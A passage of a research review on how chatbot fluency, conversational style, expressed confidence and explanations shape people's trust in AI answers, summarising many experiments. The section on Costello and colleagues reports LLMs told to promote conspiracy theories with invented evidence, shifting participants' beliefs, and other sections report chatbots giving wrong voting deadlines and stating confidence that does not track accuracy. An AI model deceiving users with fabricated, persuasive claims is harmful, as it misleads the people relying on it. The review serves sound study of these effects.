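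Voting deadlines are much closer than open-ended research to what the tenant wanted, and chatbots get many of those wrong too. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the study said it got comparable results on the web interface.

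Suppose a voter knows that Claude gets two in three of these questions right. A fluent answer would raise the voter's confidence that it is correct from 67% to 86% under the illustrative figures for human writers, but should leave it at 67% under the chatbot figures.

Citations don't solve the problem by themselves. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer. When nearly every answer comes with sources, a reader has to open them to learn anything from them.

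Newsroom America also mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, the same company has AI that greatly speeds up technical research and a chatbot that often gets voting deadlines wrong, which would be a very strange combination in a person. The two may not use the same model, though.

### From one answer to other tasks

Since performance is so uneven, a user who has seen a system do one thing has to guess what else it can do. Several experiments have studied how people make this guess, which determines what they use the system for. The experiments show people whether a system succeeded but don't vary how well it writes, so they concern a later step than the inference from fluency.

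*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) opens with an example of two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is better because it can do everything the first can and more. But a user may reasonably give the first model only arithmetic, then see the second do well at multivariable calculus and trust it with all of mathematics, so the better model makes more mistakes in practice.

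To find out how people generalise from one of an LLM's answers to another, researchers asked participants how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a certain question correctly. Participants then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one.

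The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions and used it to estimate what people would believe about eight real LLMs. They then scored how well those beliefs matched what each LLM could do. If $y$ is 1 when the LLM is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $b$ is the person's belief that it will be right, the score before normalisation is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

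A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on doubting the LLM's answers to questions it gets wrong. It corresponds to a more cautious user, who relies on the LLM only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, at 0.569. At a threshold of 99%, it had the worst, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca had the best, at 0.392.

The reversal is tiny, but it has attracted attention because it suggests that stronger models can be worse in practice when mistakes are serious. At a threshold of 99%, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions that the LLM gets wrong, so people would have been about 62% confident on the questions that GPT-4 failed and 61% on those that Alpaca failed. The larger problem is that people would have been too confident in every model on the questions it failed. GPT-4 is also several generations old,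 and the beliefs were predicted by the small model, not measured directly.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make some of these mistakes because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants asked to predict ChatGPT's performance still expected it to do worse on those problems. As problems got harder for humans, their predictions fell about half as steeply as other participants' predictions of human performance. People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem, and gained more when it solved a hard one.

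This can lead to errors in both directions. In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned the result each time. They then chose which to use for each type of problem.

| | Human success rate | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problems easy for humans | 78% | 66% |
| Problems hard for humans | 23% | 66% |

Using humans for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones gives the highest average success rate, 72%. Using AI for everything gives 66%, and using humans for everything gives about 50%. So in this experiment, rejecting the AI would have lowered the success rate much more than overusing it would.

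About half of the participants saw an AI with a name, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" with no human features. In the first group, 34% chose AI for everything, compared with 15% in the second, and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73%. This is some evidence that a conversational style makes people generalise worse, although each group had fewer than 60 people and the difference in best choices was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

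Dreyfuss and Raux also tested their idea on Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and is usually accurate. They showed about 900 current and expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All were equally useless, but some were closer to mistakes a person might make. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice about where to install it is a more human mistake than advice about baby food. The stranger mistakes led people to underrate Dewey: 39% of the parents who saw them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the human-like ones.

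In a later study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, one task after another. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. People who estimated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule requires.

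Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task is somewhat more likely to be good at another. The slow updating is harder to defend. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing contrary evidence.

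People may also use themselves as a model for AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment that found "self-projection", in which people expect an AI to choose as they would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when LLMs answer survey questions as people do, even researchers can wrongly expect the resemblance to extend to related tasks.

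### Why progress can be hard to see

Conversation can also hide progress and lead people to underestimate AI, because weak and strong models both write smoothly and the quality of their prose has little room left to improve. Suppose, again for illustration, that a strong model gives smooth answers 99% of the time and a weak one 97% of the time. Someone who starts out 50% sure that they are using the strong model should be only 55% sure after ten smooth answers in a row.

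In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) makes a similar argument in response to a wave of articles that said AI progress had hit a wall. In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, an Obsolete newsletter post about the article, Lovely calls progress "increasingly illegible". Within about a year, AI had gone from barely beating chance on PhD-level science questions to outperforming experts, but most people wouldn't notice because they don't do graduate-level science.

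Lovely's explanation, which is about what people ask, fits well with the saturation argument, which is about how the answers sound. If someone asks only easy questions, an old model and a new one will both give good answers in good prose, so the conversation will contain almost no evidence of the difference between them.

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. A simple test would be to have people talk to several unlabeled models of known capability and rank them by how capable they seem. If the saturation argument is right, people should rank the models poorly when they discuss everyday subjects and better when they bring difficult problems whose answers they can check.

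Existing experiments offer some indirect support. If people update at half the proper rate, as Biswas and colleagues found, then an opinion formed using an old chatbot could persist long after the chatbot has improved. A single silly mistake could make this worse. Lovely notes that everyday users were still using chatbots that couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry", the kind of failure that Dreyfuss and Raux found people take too seriously.

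Saturation should mostly hide progress from people who only talk to these systems. A programmer who runs the code a model writes can see whether it works, however the model describes it.

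## Experiments on conversational style and false information

Good prose could lead the tenant to believe a wrong deadline, but so could a friendly tone or the look of a chat window. Researchers can separate these influences by giving different people the same statements in different formats. If people believe a false statement more in one format than in another, the wording can't be the reason. Including true statements also helps, because a format could make people more trusting in general or worse at telling true from false, and researchers can't tell which from false statements alone.

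### The same answers in different formats

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, gave people short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers on what looked like Wikipedia pages. Another watched videos in which ChatGPT seemed to type them, and a third watched videos in which the voice assistant Alexa spoke them. Half of each person's answers were accurate, and the researchers put errors into the other half. People could catch some of these errors without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised anyone who meets a wolf to make loud noises so as not to be noticed. Participants then rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

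In two experiments with a total of 1,222 people, every group rated accurate answers higher than inaccurate ones on average. The size of this gap roughly measures how well people told the two apart. In both experiments, it was smaller for people who listened to Alexa than for people who read Wikipedia. The evidence for ChatGPT is more mixed. Its gap didn't differ significantly from Wikipedia's in the first experiment (p = 0.21) but was smaller in the second (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract states that people detected errors better in static text than with either kind of conversational agent, but the first experiment alone doesn't support this for ChatGPT. Combining the two p-values with Stouffer's method gives about 0.015, so typed conversation probably does make errors slightly harder to spot.

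ChatGPT's reputation doesn't seem to explain the effect. In the second experiment, half of the participants saw versions without a brand name, and this made no detectable difference.

Processing fluency doesn't explain the effect either. People found the typed answers about as easy to understand as the static ones, rating them 5.95 and 5.97 out of 7 in the first experiment and 5.77 and 5.90 in the second. The two formats differed much more in social presence, the feeling of interacting with an intelligent being. ChatGPT scored 3.72 on this and Wikipedia 2.49, with similar figures in the second experiment. People who felt more social presence also found the information more credible, so Anderl and colleagues suggest that it may explain part of the effect. They warn that this evidence is only correlational, since they didn't vary social presence independently. The analysis also links social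 presence to higher credibility overall, whereas the worrying result is the smaller gap between accurate and inaccurate answers. If social presence made both kinds of answer equally more credible, it wouldn't change that gap.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, similarly tested formats, using health advice in Polish. They randomly assigned 405 people, mostly students and mostly women, to read four short texts as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. Two texts were true according to a fact-checking service, including one stating that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. The two false texts promoted drinking one's own urine as a therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

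| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

Format did not significantly affect how credible people found true texts, but they rated false texts nearly half a standard deviation more credible as ChatGPT conversations than as articles, and more credible still as forum posts. So whatever makes people less critical is not specific to AI. People were still fairly sceptical, since the average rating for false texts was below the neutral midpoint of 3 in all three formats.

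Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that the fluency of AI messages may mask their errors, but this is unlikely to explain their result because they closely matched the texts in content, length and structure across all three formats. The formats differed in other ways. The article had a photograph and share buttons, and the forum post came from a user whose name suggested health expertise, which could account for some of the forum's lead. It's also unclear whether chat makes false claims more believable or the look of a news article puts readers on their guard. Testing a plain-text version with no recognisable source would help to settle this.

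Anderl and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found no difference in credibility between plain text, a Wikipedia page and ChatGPT when the display made ChatGPT's conversational nature less noticeable. The experiment also compared text written by people with text written by an LLM. Readers found the LLM's text clearer and more engaging but didn't consider it more competent or trustworthy. This comparison is closer to a test of linguistic fluency, and it gives little support to the idea that better prose alone makes a message more credible.

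### A chattier health assistant

Much of conversational polish is in the wording, so experiments that keep the wording the same can't test its full effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Liao and Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot's replies were. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, sent it to the chatbot and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants who received a highly conversational reply found the false information more credible than those who received a less conversational one.

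Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human intuition and judgment. A chatty reply seems to weaken this belief. On this account, a conversational style removes a reason to doubt the machine without giving people a reason to think it knows medicine.

Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the chattier assistant made people worse at telling good advice from bad or more trusting of everything it told them. If it made them more trusting of everything, giving a chatbot a plainer style would also make people trust its correct answers less.

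The same experiment tested whether a warning or a chance to check the answer would lower people's trust in it. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had to click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. The icon did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it.

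The people who chose to check may already have been more suspicious, so comparing them with people who didn't check may exaggerate the button's effect. Comparing participants who had to click with those who had no button avoids this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to those groups. Even in that comparison, trust was most likely lower because people had learned something about the answer. That is how a check should work, but it means the button gave people evidence without making them better judges of the chatbot's next reply. Also, every answer checked in this experiment was false. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, 19 in 20 checks would confirm the answer, and many users would probably stop clicking.

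### Results that seem to conflict

Several experiments seem to contradict these findings. In one experiment, 1,059 people in Germany read accurate advice from either a chatbot or a human scientist about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 versus 5.11 out of 7) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 versus 4.96). The researchers had expected the reverse, on the theory that people see machines as more objective.

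This experiment also varied the format. Some people saw the text appear gradually, as in a live chat, while others saw it all at once under headings. People found the gradual version more objective and credible whether it came from the chatbot or the scientist. So people can prefer a scientist to a chatbot and still find either one more believable in a conversational format. This agrees with the high ratings for forum posts in the Polish experiment. However, all the advice was accurate, so the experiment could not show whether the gradual version makes errors harder to notice.

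Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that a chatbot's politeness, another part of conversational polish, made students more careful. They gave 196 students a difficult quiz of thirty multiple-choice questions. 76 students worked alone, 68 had help from a simulated chatbot with a neutral tone, and 52 had help from one that used polite phrases such as "with respect". Both chatbots gave false answers to nine of the questions. Students learned after each question whether they had answered correctly.

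Students answered far more questions correctly with a chatbot's help, even though the chatbots were wrong 30% of the time. Those who worked alone got 39% right, compared with 68% for those who used a neutral chatbot and 69% for those who used a polite one.

Students chose the chatbot's false answer on 25% of trials with the neutral chatbot and on 20% with the polite one. These must be percentages of all thirty questions, because the quiz scores would otherwise be impossible. The polite group chose the chatbot's correct answer on 62% of trials. If that meant 62% of the twenty-one correct answers, and the 20% meant a share of the nine false ones, the group could have averaged at most 67% on the quiz, but it averaged 69%. Students therefore accepted about 83% of the neutral chatbot's false answers and about 67% of the polite one's. Politeness may have helped more than the five-point difference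 suggests, but both groups still accepted most of the false answers.

Politeness probably wasn't responsible. Pak and colleagues used LLMs to rewrite the neutral answers politely, but in their published example of the instructions they also asked for text that is "less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry". The rewritten answers were stilted. A false answer about who designed Hearst Castle ended by saying that the supposed architect's role "warrants polite further inquiry". Students may have read such answers more warily because of the awkward style, which would fit their reports of more mental effort with the polite chatbot. If so, the experiment compared fluent answers with stilted ones, and its result agrees with those of Anderl and colleagues and of Liao and Sundar.

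Research on how a machine's politeness affects people was inconsistent even before chatbots. Pak and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in which people trusted polite but unreliable automation about as much as rude but reliable automation. Guyton and colleagues (2023) later found that ruder behavior could improve performance with more advanced automation. They suggested that an impolite system makes people less sure of themselves and so more willing to follow it. This would improve performance when the system is right but reduce it when the system is wrong.

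Experiments on style may also disagree because "conversational" can mean a typing effect, a first-person voice, a question at the end, or a reply that reuses the user's words. Experiments that combine these features differently may well get different results.

### When people argue with the chatbot themselves

Ordinary users can object, ask for evidence and change the subject, which might help them notice that a chatbot is wrong or might give it more chances to persuade them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied live conversations between LLMs and 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned the LLM to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments they allowed it to lie. An automated fact-check rated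 91% of the theories false.

Unlike the experiments on format, which changed the presentation and kept the content the same, this one changed the content. The same model wrote for both groups, so its prose should have been about equally good, but it mostly misled one of them. If people can tell during a conversation that a fluent chatbot is misleading them, those who heard arguments for the theory should have changed their beliefs less and come away with less trust in AI.

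One participant thought it 49% likely that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After a conversation in which GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, the participant's estimate rose to 99%. Most people's estimates changed much less. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards.

| | LLM argued for the theory | LLM argued against it |
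|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (scale of 0 to 100) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Share of the LLM's checkable claims that were false | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Perceived strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information it seemed to provide (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Rise in trust in generative AI (1 to 7) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The misleading conversations changed beliefs about as much as the others, and people thought the arguments in them were stronger. A second experiment with the ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results for belief, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

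Trust in AI increased in both groups, including the group that the LLM was misleading. The evidence that trust increased more in the misled group is weaker. The difference was 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and it fell just short of statistical significance in the second experiment (p = 0.078). The difference may also have little to do with falsehood. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so an LLM that argued for the theory was confirming a suspicion. They rated it as more collaborative than an LLM that argued against the theory and contradicted them. People may have trusted the more agreeable partner a little more. Ruling this out would require an LLM that agreed with people both when they were right and when they were wrong.

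Truth did have some advantages. Among people who heard arguments against a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but arguments in favour now raised it by only 4.6. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where the LLM was supposed to argue for a theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against it instead. But its arguments were also less persuasive when it did argue in favour. Its prose was presumably just as good as before, so the content of the arguments must matter to people too.

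Even in the first two experiments, most of the LLM's claims in favour of the theories were true. Its answers could still mislead people by including suggestive facts without the context that would have made them harmless. A user who checked every sentence would find few errors and might still come away with a false belief, so a button that verifies individual claims offers limited protection.

The fourth experiment used four more advanced models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Three promoted the theories as instructed. GPT-5.2 mostly refused and argued against the theories instead, so belief in them fell by 14.0 points among the people it had been told to convince.

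| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Whether participants ended up better or worse informed therefore depended largely on what the developer had trained the model to refuse. People who talked to Gemini or Grok heard mostly false claims and still moved towards the theory by 16 to 21 points, at least as much as those who talked to the older GPT-4o, which made far fewer false claims.

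The misled participants didn't hold on to their new beliefs. After each misleading conversation, another instance of the LLM told the participant about the deception and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The person who had reached 99% on the aircraft theory dropped to 10%. So people still responded to evidence, but they had lacked it while talking to the chatbot. A user at home usually gets no such correction.

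People who already trusted AI more moved further in both directions, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent users of AI moved 4.2 points less. This suggests experience may teach people some caution, although frequent users also differ from others in ways unrelated to practice. But Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found that, among people who read the ChatGPT conversations, how often someone used LLMs was unrelated to how credible they found the false texts (r = −0.06).

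### Believing an answer and rating the system

Except in Liao and Sundar's single exchange, Pak and colleagues' quiz, and the live conversations about conspiracy theories, participants saw screenshots or videos that researchers had prepared, and they had no stake in the answer. Anderl and colleagues think real interaction would strengthen the effect of conversation because people would feel more social presence. That is plausible, but real users can also ask a follow-up question that exposes a mistake.

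The small number of topics is a more serious weakness. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's averages for false information depend on two texts, about urine therapy and blood pressure. With 405 readers, they can be fairly sure how similar people respond to these claims in each format, but much less sure about false claims in general. Recruiting more readers wouldn't change that. For example, a forum might be especially convincing about a home remedy but unconvincing about tax law.

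Results also depend on what researchers ask. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and estimated how likely they were to share it. Conversations against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in favour increased it by less than 9 points with every model, even though both kinds of conversation had changed private beliefs by about the same amount. People seem to need more convincing to repeat a claim in public than to believe it.

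People's belief in an answer can also differ from their opinion of its source. When Anderl and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted each source in general, participants rated online encyclopedias well above chatbots and voice assistants. Yet they found the same answers more credible when a conversational agent seemed to give them. Anyone who had asked only about general trust would have predicted the opposite. The tenant might likewise tell a pollster that chatbots are unreliable and then write to the landlord about the thirty-day deadline.

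The credibility ratings in these experiments don't measure what people think a chatbot can do. Someone may accept its advice on wolves without forming any view of its ability at law or mathematics, or may be impressed by its abilities but doubt a particular answer. The closest evidence comes from a study by Lalot, described in a release on idw, a German science news service. When a chatbot addressed the user by name and referred to earlier conversations, participants judged it more competent and benevolent, and were more willing to use it and share personal information with it. They didn't rate its integrity or their overall trust in it significantly higher. Remembering a name is a real but very minor ability, and it doesn't indicate whether the chatbot knows the law on deposits.

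## How expressed confidence, length and the AI label affect belief

The tenant's chatbot gave the deadline as thirty days, without a "probably" or an "I think". People often take a speaker's certainty as a sign of accuracy, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. Confidence is different from fluency, because a text can be fluent but hesitant ("It is most likely thirty days, although I would check the statute") or clumsy but confident ("Deadline thirty day, hundred percent").

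Price and Stone named the heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). They asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Wake Forest University's early account of the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident adviser, although both predicted the same number of stocks correctly. The students also tended to think the overconfident adviser knew more.

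Trusting confident speakers can be sensible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence and accuracy often go together in people, though the link can be weak. Like ease of reading, confidence is a useful cue only where it predicts accuracy.

### When confidence backfires

Confident people can lose more credibility than hesitant ones when they turn out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, using two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, people at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people assume confidence is a valid cue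 until they see how well a particular person's confidence matches the facts.

Sah and colleagues tested how much this depends on feedback. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from five photographs and let them revise each estimate after hearing from an adviser. The adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and expressed either high or low confidence. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could pay to find out. The table shows how far participants moved toward the adviser's estimate, as an average fraction of the distance from their own first estimate.

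| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, people followed confident advisers more than hesitant ones, whether or not the advice was right. With free feedback, the difference between confident and hesitant advisers was not statistically significant, but people moved 0.82 of the way towards accurate advisers and only 0.53 of the way towards inaccurate ones.

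Participants who could pay for feedback did so only 22% of the time. Feedback cost one lottery ticket, a high price when a photograph could earn at most two. Although the price was the same for every adviser, participants bought feedback on confident advisers less often (0.63 times out of five, on average) than on hesitant ones (1.58 times).

Chatbot users are mostly like the people who had to pay, because checking takes time. A confident answer may make the tenant less likely to check, and so less likely to find the mistake that would have discredited the chatbot.

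Overconfidence doesn't always hurt a person's reputation, even when others discover it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had people compare confident and cautious partners or advisers before and after learning how they had actually performed. Partners and advisers who had expressed unjustified confidence in words ended up with a worse reputation than cautious ones. Those who had shown it only through their manner still had a better reputation, unless their manner clearly referred to a claim that others could check. "The deadline is thirty days" is such a claim, so a tenant who finds it false should think less of the chatbot. The authoritative tone of three well-organised paragraphs may be harder to hold against it, though this is a guess because the experiments tested how people judge other people.

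### What readers learn from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues compared how confident LLMs were in their answers with how confident readers became in them. Each of the 301 American participants saw 40 questions and an LLM's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

The researchers measured the models' confidence from internal probabilities, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 assigned to options A to D. For trivia questions, they had GPT-4o mini produce a short answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

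In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The researchers then calculated the AUC for each set of confidence estimates (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

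The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers were also much less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers were overconfident.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates that overconfidence. The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. A reader with a fair idea of how these models usually performed would have looked overconfident on this set. The choice of questions can't explain the readers' poor discrimination, because the AUC doesn't depend on a reader's overall confidence.

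People who thought they knew a topic well were not detectably better at judging answers about it (with GPT-3.5, an AUC of 0.600 versus 0.579). But participants rated their own knowledge, and most lacked real expertise, so experts might still do better.

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw answers that said "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Surer wording made readers much more confident, and so did length. They trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

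The fluent, hundred-word explanations made readers believe the answers more but didn't help them spot errors. Readers' average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. Someone who reads a bare statement has little to go on except the question, the answer and their own knowledge, so the long explanations added no useful information about whether the answer was right.

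Processing fluency is unlikely to cause the length effect, since a long explanation takes more effort to read than a short one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and used length as a cue. Readers might also have reasoned that anyone who can give so many reasons must know the subject. Good prose is persuasive because readers make the same inference, based on their experience of human writers.

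### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond so strongly to "I am not sure", a chatbot could help them by using the phrase when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgments from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination were closer to the model's than with the default explanations, for all three models.

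Because this was a simulation, no participant used a chatbot whose wording was consistently informative. People might learn to rely more on such a chatbot, or might stop noticing its warnings.

The longer explanations also differed in more than how much doubt they expressed. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it added that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which makes no sense for carts that are stuck together. Some readers may have doubted such answers because the reasons were bad, a problem the bare statements avoid.

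In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgments about the LLM but didn't make their own answers more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the LLM's, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. Unlike these participants, the tenant can look up the statute.

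All three models are several generations old, but some newer experiments had similar results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on incorrect ones.

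The kind of explanation may matter less than whether one is given. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that different explanation conditions substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how an AI's expressions of doubt affect people who can look things up. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). The answers were otherwise the same.

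| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person expressions of doubt from the AI made people agree with it less and answer more accurately. General expressions of doubt had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 when the AI expressed no doubt).

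People without the AI did best, but the AI was wrong half the time, so this is weak evidence about more accurate chatbots. People who saw the AI's answers stated without doubt did better than people working alone on the questions it got right (88.5% versus 77.9%), but much worse on the questions it got wrong (33.0% versus 64.7%). If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, it would start to help them once it was right about 75% of the time.

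The experiment also suggests that chatbot users might rarely get the feedback that would expose a confident mistake. People without the AI reported doing their own web search for about 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. The answers included links, and people who saw the AI said they had used them for roughly two thirds of the questions, but they clicked on them for only about a third. One participant explained that a link's title was enough if it agreed with the AI.

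Kim and colleagues assigned expressions of doubt at random, so "I'm not sure" was no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one. These expressions helped partly by making people more cautious in general. Even on answers that expressed no doubt, the first-person group was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw the AI express doubt.

Adding doubt to answers at random is much less useful when a system is usually right. In the first-person group, adding doubt raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. These figures are rough and come from an exploratory analysis. If the same effects held for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, adding doubt at random would lower users' accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. Doubt would help users of such a chatbot only if it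 appeared mainly on wrong answers.

### Whether current models can express useful doubt

Recent studies give mixed evidence on whether models' stated confidence predicts whether their answers are correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. The models seldom chose "low", and their ratings did not predict correctness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task of guessing authors' ages. In five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a high rating mostly reflected which model gave it.

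Rabanser and colleagues' results for recent models were more encouraging, so how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy probably depends on the task and on how researchers obtain the confidence estimate. A model may do well on customer-service tasks and still give confidence estimates that don't indicate when it has misjudged someone's age.

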